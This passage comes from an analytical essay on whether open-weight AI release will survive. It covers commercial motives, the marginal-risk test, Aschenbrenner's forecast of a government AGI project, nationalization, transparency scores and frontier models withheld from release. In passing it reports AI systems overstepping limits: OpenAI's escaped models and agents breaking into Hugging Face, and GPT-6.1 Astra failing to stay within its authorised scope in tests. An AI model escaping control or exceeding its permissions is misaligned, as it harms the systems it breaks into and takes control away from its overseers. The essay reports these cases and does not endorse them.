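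The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*), takes a similar position. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, wrote in BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) that software companies build with both open and closed models, and that restricting the open ones would raise their costs. She wanted governments to regulate how an organisation uses a model, regardless of how the developer released it. The group appealed to lawmakers again in December 2026, arguing that companies in every sector benefit from open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

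But BSA supports some restrictions. In a July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, it recommended "narrowly tailored safeguards" for frontier models that pose national security risks (BSA, 2026). These safeguards could apply to an open-weight model that is capable enough.

### The marginal-risk test

A government could ban open release even if it were very profitable, so defenders also need to answer the argument about misuse. Their usual answer comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which argues that a release should be judged by its *marginal risk*, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

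To apply the test, an analyst picks a specific threat, such as a certain kind of cyberattack, and estimates how often attackers succeed with existing tools against existing defences. The analyst then estimates how much the new model would change that rate, allowing for any new defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds 4% of the time today and would succeed 5% of the time with the new model. The marginal risk, which is *p* in the decision rule above, is one percentage point. Critics who blame the model for the whole 5% overstate its effect.

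This is the right comparison for judging a single release, but it can mislead when developers release many models in succession. If each of ten models adds one percentage point to an attacker's success rate, the rate rises from 4% to 14%, although no single release looked dangerous. A regulator would therefore have to compare each release with the risk at a fixed date, or limit the total risk.

The risk an open release adds also depends on which tools attackers can already use. *Big Tech USA contro il ban dei modelli AI open source*, an article on the Italian site Punto Informatico, reports a preliminary finding by British and American government institutes that two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, were much weaker at cyber tasks than American models. The finding doesn't support the site's conclusion that attackers could not use them, because a closed model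 that refuses to help may be less useful to an attacker than a weaker one with its safeguards removed. It suggests that these two releases added little risk only if attackers could also get around the closed models' safeguards.

### How bond markets reacted to open releases

Björkegren tested whether financial markets respond differently to open and closed models. He measured how yields on US government bonds (the return investors receive for lending to the government) changed from 15 trading days before a model's release to 15 days after, for 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. Because many of these periods overlapped, he used a regression to separate each release's effect from those of the others and from the general trend.

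Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. The models' performance, their distance from the frontier and changes in AGI forecasts did not explain the difference between open and closed releases. Among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no clear difference.

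One theory holds that long-term interest rates rise when people expect either enormous abundance or human extinction, since both make saving less worthwhile. On that theory, open releases made investors think extreme outcomes were more likely. Björkegren also suggests a more mundane explanation, that open models encourage many firms to borrow and invest in their own AI systems. This explanation would support the case for openness, because it would mean investors expect companies to build on open models.

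The study can't tell these explanations apart. It also assumes that developers' release dates did not coincide with other market news. The rise around open releases is the less certain half of the result, since in some of Björkegren's checks it was hard to distinguish from the normal trend.

It also does not show that openness is profitable for the developer. Björkegren found that in 2023 and 2024, shares in Meta, Nvidia and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones. The pattern was too noisy to support a conclusion, but it is no evidence that open models are good for chip sales. When Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025, commentators blamed DeepSeek's open-weight model R1.

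### When the strategy changes

A firm that publishes for strategic reasons will stop when those reasons no longer apply. Zuckerberg's essay no longer describes Meta's practice. His argument depended on Meta not selling access to models, so it would no longer hold if Meta began to sell access or came to see its best model as too valuable to share. Nvidia could also stop publishing, for instance if open models began to run mainly on other companies' chips.

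Developers may also keep publishing weights while disclosing less about how they made the models. Most of the commercial benefits above require only the weights. Nvidia's customers don't need to see a model's training data before they buy chips to run it, and Lindy could cut its costs without knowing how DeepSeek trained its model. The benefits that depend on published research are recruitment and the exchange of ideas, which leading developers can most easily get in other ways. The commercial case is therefore a much stronger reason to expect open-weight models to last than to expect open-source models or open science to last.

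Defenders reply that open release doesn't depend on any single company. When one company stops publishing its models, a rival can publish its own and win the users who want a model to download. Releases since 2023 support this. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek followed Meta with open-weight models, and later even Google and OpenAI released some. Meta's retreat therefore does little to weaken the argument.

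The reply holds only if another developer always has a good enough model, the money to train its successor and permission to publish it. As training costs rise, fewer companies can afford to give their models away. Many of the best open-weight models now come from China, so Chinese export restrictions could remove several of the remaining suppliers at once.

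## The case that governments will take control

In the forecasts so far, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to publish. Another view is that company secrecy is a step toward state control. A developer that stops publishing keeps a valuable technology in a few buildings, among a few hundred people, so officials know where to find it. If they come to see the technology as a weapon, they also have a reason to take control of it.

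### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). His main claim was a forecast that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, though he also thought this was the least bad option.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the military value of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He expected AGI to lead to superintelligence within a few years, because AI systems would take over the work of improving AI. A lead of a few months might then decide a war. He thought the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, since an enemy could, for example, use new kinds of stealthy drones to destroy nuclear weapons before launch. Superintelligence would also have civilian uses,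 but he expected security to come first, as it had with nuclear technology.

The next premise is that companies can't keep such a technology from foreign spies. Aschenbrenner thought a private company probably couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing the weights if it made doing so its top priority. Good enough security would mean vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, moving them into secure government facilities and physically defending the data centres. He suggested that this premise alone might make a government project necessary.

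He also argued that no chief executive should command something so powerful. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow, because somebody would have to make wartime decisions on poor information, such as whether to delay training for three months if safety results were ambiguous and a rival was catching up. He trusted the state's chain of command, with its courts and constitutional limits, more than a company board.

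Aschenbrenner concluded that the US government would lead AI development, though it might not own the companies. The arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing, or a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud companies. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could sell civilian products once the danger had passed. He also allowed for open-weight models, as long as they stayed a couple of years behind the frontier.

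The argument depends heavily on how fast AI develops. Aschenbrenner allowed that regulation might be enough if progress is slower. He also had a financial interest in the idea that AGI was close, since he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

The evidence on espionage is thin. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy agency would keep a successful theft secret. If the assertion is true, companies need help with security, but that alone would not show that the government should run the whole project.

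### How the forecast stands in December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. In December 2026 that period is only beginning, so it is too early to call him wrong.

Aschenbrenner was right that the security establishment would take an interest in superintelligence, which was still a fringe topic in Washington when he wrote. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported.

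There is no public sign of the project. The leading developers haven't merged, and the known sums are far smaller than his forecast. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up science. A trillion dollars would be about 200 times that total, which works out to roughly $18 million for each of the programme's 278 projects.

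The government has so far relied heavily on AI companies to supervise themselves. Officials met them around the start of December to discuss the voluntary accord that Trump and the companies' leaders had signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

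A bigger problem for Aschenbrenner is that something close to one of his triggers has already happened. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to help convince officials that they needed a project. In July 2026 OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, and five months later the companies were still promising to hire their own auditors. He could reasonably reply that Hugging Face is less critical than a power grid, and that governments also dismissed Covid until a few weeks before they shut down their economies. But that reply makes his forecast compatible with almost any delay before the end of 2028.

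### Degrees of control

The forecast is also hard to judge because what would count as a government project is unclear. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government can have at least five roles, several of them at once.

| Government's role | What the government can do | What the developer still decides |
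|---|---|---|
| Customer | Set conditions for its own purchases, or stop buying | Whether to accept the conditions, and what to offer everyone else |
| Tester | Examine a model and warn about what it can do | Whether to release the model, if testing is all the law provides for |
| Licensor | Refuse permission to train, release or export a model | What to build and sell within the terms of the licence |
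| Classifier | Make methods or results secret and punish people who disclose them | How to organise the work, using staff the state has cleared |
| Owner | Appoint the managers, if its stake is large enough | Nothing, if the state owns the whole company and chooses to run it |

The roles are ordered roughly from weaker to stronger, but a small stake without voting rights gives a government much less power than licensing does. The licensor and the classifier matter most for openness. A government that is only a customer can't normally stop a developer publishing a model for other people, and one that owns a developer might decide to publish. Classification can stop researchers from publishing work they would gladly share.

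### Soft nationalization

People who expect "soft nationalization" think a government will gain control of AI companies by accumulating powers over them, without having to buy them. It might first require developers to report large training runs, and later to ask permission for them. After another security scare, it might demand clearances for key researchers and a seat on the board. No single step would look like a takeover, but eventually the company would need official approval for most important decisions.

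Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that this kind of nationalization has already begun. He includes equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases under this heading. His examples include reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government a 5% stake, and that India might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI.

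This definition is too broad. If subsidies count, most rich countries have nationalized their farms. A better test is whether the government can stop a developer from doing something the developer wants to do. The order that led Anthropic to close two models in June 2026 meets that test, while a 5% stake without voting rights would not.

Kalash is more persuasive about why companies might cooperate. Many people distrust AI companies, and a public share in the profits could make the companies more acceptable. Companies may therefore willingly give a government some of its powers over them.

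The law also makes gradual control easier than a purchase. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that an American administration can tighten export controls or invoke emergency economic powers without Congress, but would need Congress to expropriate a company. The emergency powers require an unusual threat from abroad, but Redwood Research expects losing frontier AI to another country to qualify. A developer couldn't easily escape by moving abroad, because the government could block it from transferring its money and model weights.

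### How openness changes the odds

Developers' choices about openness affect how easily a government can take control. Bostrom reasoned that openness about capabilities makes nationalization more likely because officials can see when to act, while openness about science and code makes it less likely because there is less to seize. If groups in many countries have the same science and code, the others carry on after a government takes over one laboratory. Bostrom added that open research might foster a research culture hostile to government control.

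The developer most exposed to government control is therefore one that tells everyone what its models can do but keeps the weights and methods private. API licensing pushes companies towards this position, because they have to advertise their models' abilities to attract customers. A company that also warns officials about the dangers of its next model is even more exposed. The least exposed developer would publish its code and say little about where it expects the research to lead.

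Technical openness makes computing power more important, and Bostrom noted that governments can control computing power more easily than a sudden breakthrough by a small group. They might therefore try to control chips and data centres. Training has also become much more expensive since Bostrom wrote. If only a handful of companies can afford to use a published method, a government that wants to control the most advanced AI needs to supervise only those companies.

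### Why governments might stop short

The opposing view is that governments don't need to take over AI development and would do it badly. The people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies. A government that took over a company would need them to stay, probably for less money and under closer surveillance, and some would leave. Foreign researchers might not get security clearance. Aschenbrenner doesn't really dispute this. He called Washington "infamously dysfunctional" and was not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thought startups would be worse.

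The companies also have political weight, because many voters own shares in several of them through pension funds and would be angry if a takeover destroyed their value. *AI wars*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, pointed out that investors in superintelligence could lose either way, because the technology might fail, or it might prove so powerful that Washington insists on monopolizing it. Investors who expect the state to take the profits will fund less research, so a government that wants its country to stay ahead has a reason to leave them a share.

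Public calls for a takeover are weak evidence that one is coming, because governments have often ignored such calls. Adam Thierer, who argues against far-reaching political control of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution eventually produces demands for it.

A government can meet many of its needs through contracts and narrower rules. It can buy models for its own use, test new ones for dangerous abilities and set security standards to keep the weights from foreign spies. Even if AI made it cheap to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, centralized control might not be the only answer. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) mentions an alternative, a monitoring regime that would intercept destructive uses in time.

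A company can refuse to sign a contract, and a government that can't get what it wants as a customer may take a stronger role. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War clashed over the military use of AI. The Cairo Review credits the dispute with bringing the question of nationalization into public view. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, warned that companies which threaten white-collar jobs and also shun the military will bring nationalization on themselves. Sam Altman said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but he thought this unlikely "on the current trajectory".

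American hostility to state ownership is also a weaker obstacle than it used to be. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. From the left, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that oligarchs shouldn't control it. Ackerman is concerned about the power of the companies' owners and Aschenbrenner mainly about China, but either concern could support the same law.

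### One project or several

A government that took charge would still have to choose between merging the developers and supervising them separately. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its writers call rough, examines this choice. Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though they stress their uncertainty.

Their main worry is concentrated power. If there are several projects, each has rivals who understand the technology well enough to expose its wrongdoing and who gain by doing so. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems to others, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. A single project would probably also work closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power to resist a coup. The state could write checks and balances into the project's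 rules, but a project with no competitors could abandon them more easily.

The note only partly supports Aschenbrenner on security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a much more attractive target, and China might respond by trying harder and sooner to steal its weights. Forethought therefore thinks centralization is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, the thief that worries Aschenbrenner most. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies. This is a serious objection to his claim that the threat of espionage alone justifies a government project.

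Forethought also rejects the argument that rising costs will leave room for only one developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training AGI costs $100 billion and the whole market is worth $250 billion. Two companies that split the market equally would each earn $125 billion and cover their costs. Three would each earn about $83 billion and lose money. High costs can therefore limit the number of developers and still leave more than one.

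Some of Forethought's proposals would use state power to make developers share more. A government could require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best one. Or it could limit a central project to training and safety testing, and let private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Neither proposal would restore the openness norm, since the public would not get the weights, but both show that state control need not mean complete secrecy.

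Others have worked on what a central project should look like. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends seven safety features for a scenario in which the American government has control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project shared between governments, though Forethought doesn't currently plan to pursue the idea further.

### Four questions in dispute

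The three views disagree on four questions, one of which is whether developers are becoming less open, and why. Leading developers who only want to protect their profits can stop at API licensing. If developers are becoming less open because officials ask them to, that is better evidence for the third view, that governments will take control.

They also disagree about which historical precedent fits. Aschenbrenner's model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. People who expect openness to survive can point to cryptography, where governments relaxed their controls. Biology, by contrast, has a history of limits on publishing particular findings.

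A government could acquire every role in the table and still control only part of frontier AI development. It can give orders to a company on its own territory, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and it has much less power over foreign developers.

Finally, the case for government control depends on whether closing models slows the spread of capability. A government that imposes secrecy gives up the benefits of openness, and it gets very little in return if followers can match a private model within months. Companies have more to gain from closing, and governments have more reason to make them, if secrecy keeps followers years behind.

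## What developers have released and withheld since 2019

Since 2019 the leading American developers have told the public less and less about how they build their models, though several have given some models away. The change began at OpenAI, with three decisions about its GPT series.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published a paper describing it, but held back the full model's weights, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) that month, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

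The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, and OpenAI reported the results with the final release. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

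It is unclear whether OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 prevented any harm. The model may have been too weak to be dangerous, and anyone with enough computing power could rebuild it from the paper. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and two computer science graduates published their own full-size copy that month.

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI still disclosed the model's size, design and mix of training data, but it kept the weights and in June began offering approved customers access through an API. It said that sales would pay for research, that few small organisations could run such a large model themselves, and that it could step in if customers misused the model. The second is a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, which leaves one commercial reason and one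 safety reason. In September OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. Exclusivity is a commercial term, although caution could also explain sharing the model with only one trusted company.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped describing its methods too. Its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever told James Vincent of The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. His answer is unusually good evidence of motive, because putting safety first would have made the company look better.

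OpenAI published a long account of the dangerous behaviour that testers had found in GPT-4. The company was becoming more secretive about how its models worked, but it still told the public a good deal about their risks.

### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular study by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its main model, such as the size of the training data or the names of outside testers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

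Those averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall, because the researchers changed their method each time. In 2023 they scored ten companies on what was already public. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) counted 233 pieces of information that companies had not previously made public. Three companies each earned roughly half their points from new information. Much of the rise therefore came from companies disclosing more when asked. OpenAI's only new disclosure that year was a clarification about detecting machine-generated content.

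The changes in 2025 were larger. Only nine indicators were unchanged, and some became stricter. Only seven companies submitted reports, so the researchers compiled reports for six others, which on average scored about half as much as the seven. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, so roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall came from the change in which companies were scored.

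Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

(Wan and colleagues also give lower 2025 scores in one passage, 28 for Meta and 43 for Anthropic, but the scores in the table are the ones that fit their overall average.)

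These six companies scored higher on average in 2025 than in 2023, but only because AI21 Labs and Amazon started so low. The average for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rose from 44.5 in 2023 to about 52 in 2024, then fell to about 38 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI had the most transparent models of the six in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025. Both companies wrote their own reports in 2024 and 2025, so a change in who compiled the information can't explain their falls. Stricter indicators may explain part of them.

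Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and published no technical report. These examples are better evidence of declining openness than the averages, because they don't depend on how the researchers designed the index.

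### What companies say about withholding

Companies gave the researchers mostly commercial or legal reasons for withholding information. In 2024 some cited trade secrets, and others feared that describing their training data would expose them to lawsuits. Some didn't have the information, or would have needed lawyers, engineers and executives to approve its release. In 2025 Anthropic said for 27 of the 100 indicators that it was withholding proprietary information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property".

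Google also cited security, arguing that details of its training data could help people corrupt that data, and that figures on computing could help attackers and competitors work out how it built its models. This may be true of some details. But Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for it, and one might expect a security-minded company to hide that information first. It is also hard to see how OpenAI makes the public safer by no longer naming its computing provider.

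Lawsuits give companies a motive for secrecy that has little to do with safety or competition. Wan and colleagues note that copyright cases discourage developers from describing their training data, and that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. They expected European Union law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, to raise later scores. If companies publish these summaries without losing their lead, that would suggest the summaries don't reveal their trade secrets.

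The breakdown by topic fits the forecast in OpenAI's Charter. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 0% on computing and on the properties of their training data, but 60% on risks and 80% on the safeguards built into their models. DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, scored 44% on computing and only 20% on risks. However, a purely commercial company might make the same choices as OpenAI and Anthropic, since business customers ask about risks while rivals would most like to know about methods.

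IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million. Its openness shows that secrecy is a choice, but shows little about what a frontier developer would lose by being equally open, because IBM has no frontier lead to protect and sells to businesses that want to know how their supplier built its model.

### Open weights, undisclosed data

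Developers that publish weights can also become less open. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured this using Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Trained annotators recorded what each developer had disclosed for the 200 most downloaded models in each week. This came to 2,875 models in all, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

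Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data was disclosed and available. That share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. Models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% of downloads to 43.1%, overtaking those with available data for the first time in 2025. The researchers call models with disclosed and available data "truly open source", but the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training code, so fewer downloads probably meet it.

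The figures measure downloads, which can change even if no developer changes its policy. Before 2023, the most popular models were mainly small ones for searching and sorting text. Large models that generate text and images, whose developers disclose less, then took much of their share of downloads.

Models published by companies also fell from 69% to 37% of downloads, while those published by individual users rose from 17% to 39%. More than half of the fall in data disclosure came between 2022 and 2023, just as hobbyists began to adapt Stable Diffusion in large numbers. Many of them may have carelessly left out information, and the share of downloads going to models with no documented licence also rose, from 17% to 31%.

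The study is therefore weak evidence that developers are deliberately hiding their data, but it does show that someone who downloads a popular model today is much less likely to be able to find out what its maker trained it on.

### Delayed papers at Google DeepMind

Research papers are harder to track than weights, because outsiders don't see the ones a company holds back. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris, who had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its rivals.

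The sources were anonymous, and nobody has published a count of delayed papers. But seven is a fairly large number of sources for such a story, and Google DeepMind did not deny the account in its reply. It said it was updating its policies in ways that preserved its teams' ability to publish. The account is also consistent with the commercial reasons that Google gave Wan and colleagues that year.

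The six-month embargo looks mostly commercial. The delay is long enough to matter to a competitor, but someone planning a biological attack could use the paper just as well when it came out. Suppressing an unflattering comparison with a rival protects a company's reputation, and if the comparison concerned safety, the public lost information it could have used.

### Meta and OpenAI move both ways

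Meta has changed direction more than once. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. From Llama 2 that July to Llama 4 in April 2025, it let almost anyone download its leading models. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, as Axios reported. In August it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, and Mark Zuckerberg called on the United States to lower barriers for open models, according to the Hindustan Times.

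Commercial motives explain this well. Meta gave its models away while it was trying to catch up, then kept a new one closed when it hoped that model would compete with the leaders. Muse Glimmer could still bring in users and outside ideas while Meta kept Muse Spark to itself. Safety may also have played a part. In September 2026 ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had cited a delay to a Muse model over safety and security concerns. But he was arguing against an industry-wide slowdown, so it suited him to show that companies could restrain themselves.

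In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It published two sizes under a licence with few restrictions but withheld the training data. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it did not release. OpenAI could therefore keep its strongest model private and still compete for customers who wanted a model they could download.

OpenAI took the risk of misuse seriously enough to postpone gpt-oss for further safety checks. Its staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Running this test suggests that OpenAI cared about more than attracting customers, though its motive may have been fear of lawsuits.

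These releases fit the rule that leaders close their models first while followers keep publishing theirs, except that a leader may also publish a weaker model. So releasing an open-weight model doesn't show that a company has returned to openness, and how it treats its best model is better evidence.

### Limits on dangerous abilities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected companies and other organisations so that they could use the model's hacking ability to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers found them.

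Anthropic turned away people who would have paid to use the model, which is good evidence that it restricted the model for safety. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic was short of computing power, because it might have been unable to serve many more customers anyway. Restricting the model also drew attention to how powerful it was.

OpenAI placed narrower limits on GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The version OpenAI began selling that month refuses advanced cyber requests but can do other work. Security firms would pay for the withheld abilities, so this decision too fits a safety motive.

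The government had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 only a few months earlier, so OpenAI may have limited Astra partly to avoid another request, and not only for profit or safety. If so, the limits are evidence of government influence as well as of the company's own concern.

### Models that stay inside the company

Later that September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Cancelling a finished product is expensive, so this is one of the clearest signs that safety can take priority over sales. But a company concerned only about lawsuits and angry customers might have made the same decision, because a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into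 Hugging Face that summer.

The disagreement inside the companies seems to go well beyond one model. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

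The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could be a small share of the workforce. But two dozen sources is a large number for a report of this kind. Many employees of such companies also own shares that would gain value from a successful launch, which makes them more believable when they argue against one. Their fears are weaker evidence of what executives will decide.

An earlier study asked researchers what they expected companies to do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven working at frontier companies and four who had left them. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected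 public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on the government. (On a broader question, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use.)

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers looked for researchers who had worked on AI that improves itself. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The percentages therefore show little about what AI researchers in general think, but the interviewees' reasons are more useful.

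Most of the reasons for withholding such a model were commercial. In 12 interviews, researchers said that releasing it would help competitors. In ten, they raised the shortage of computing power. One researcher gave the example that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company might earn more by using the model for its own research than by renting it out. Worries about security or the technology spreading came up in only six interviews. The pressure to earn revenue and satisfy investors came up in ten interviews as a reason to release. One interviewee suggested that companies might do both, by keeping the best model and selling cheaper ones distilled from it.

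The interviewees and Axios's sources give different motives for the same outcome. A company's internal use of the model could help show which motive it has. A company that withholds a model for profit should want its staff to use it as much as possible, while one that fears losing control of the model should restrict internal use as well, or delay training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It is hard to explain such a delay as an attempt to keep a useful tool from competitors, though outsiders have only the company's word for it.

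### More openness about capabilities

Developers began to reveal more about what their systems could do while they withheld methods and models. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors. Mills reported that Anthropic had also demonstrated an unreleased model, which one of its mathematicians used to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old.

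Mathematics suits this kind of disclosure because outsiders can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. But they can't learn from a collection of successes how often the model failed or how much the work cost. Publishing successes is also excellent advertising, so it is weak evidence that a company would disclose information that could hurt it.

OpenAI gave away more the following month, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

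His measure, log-perplexity, shows how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

**L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ**

*N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A lower *L* means better predictions. On a sample of OpenAI's own computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, which began to solve open problems in mathematics, scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

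Pachocki expected further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure and stay within them until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

The measure has serious weaknesses, and Pachocki listed several of them himself. Developers test on different texts, and the score doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them had come from later stages of training.

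Rivals can learn from the figures how far OpenAI has got, but not how it got there, so publishing them is almost pure capability openness. OpenAI did give up something of value, which makes it more plausible that the company was concerned about safety, but a common limit would also protect whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

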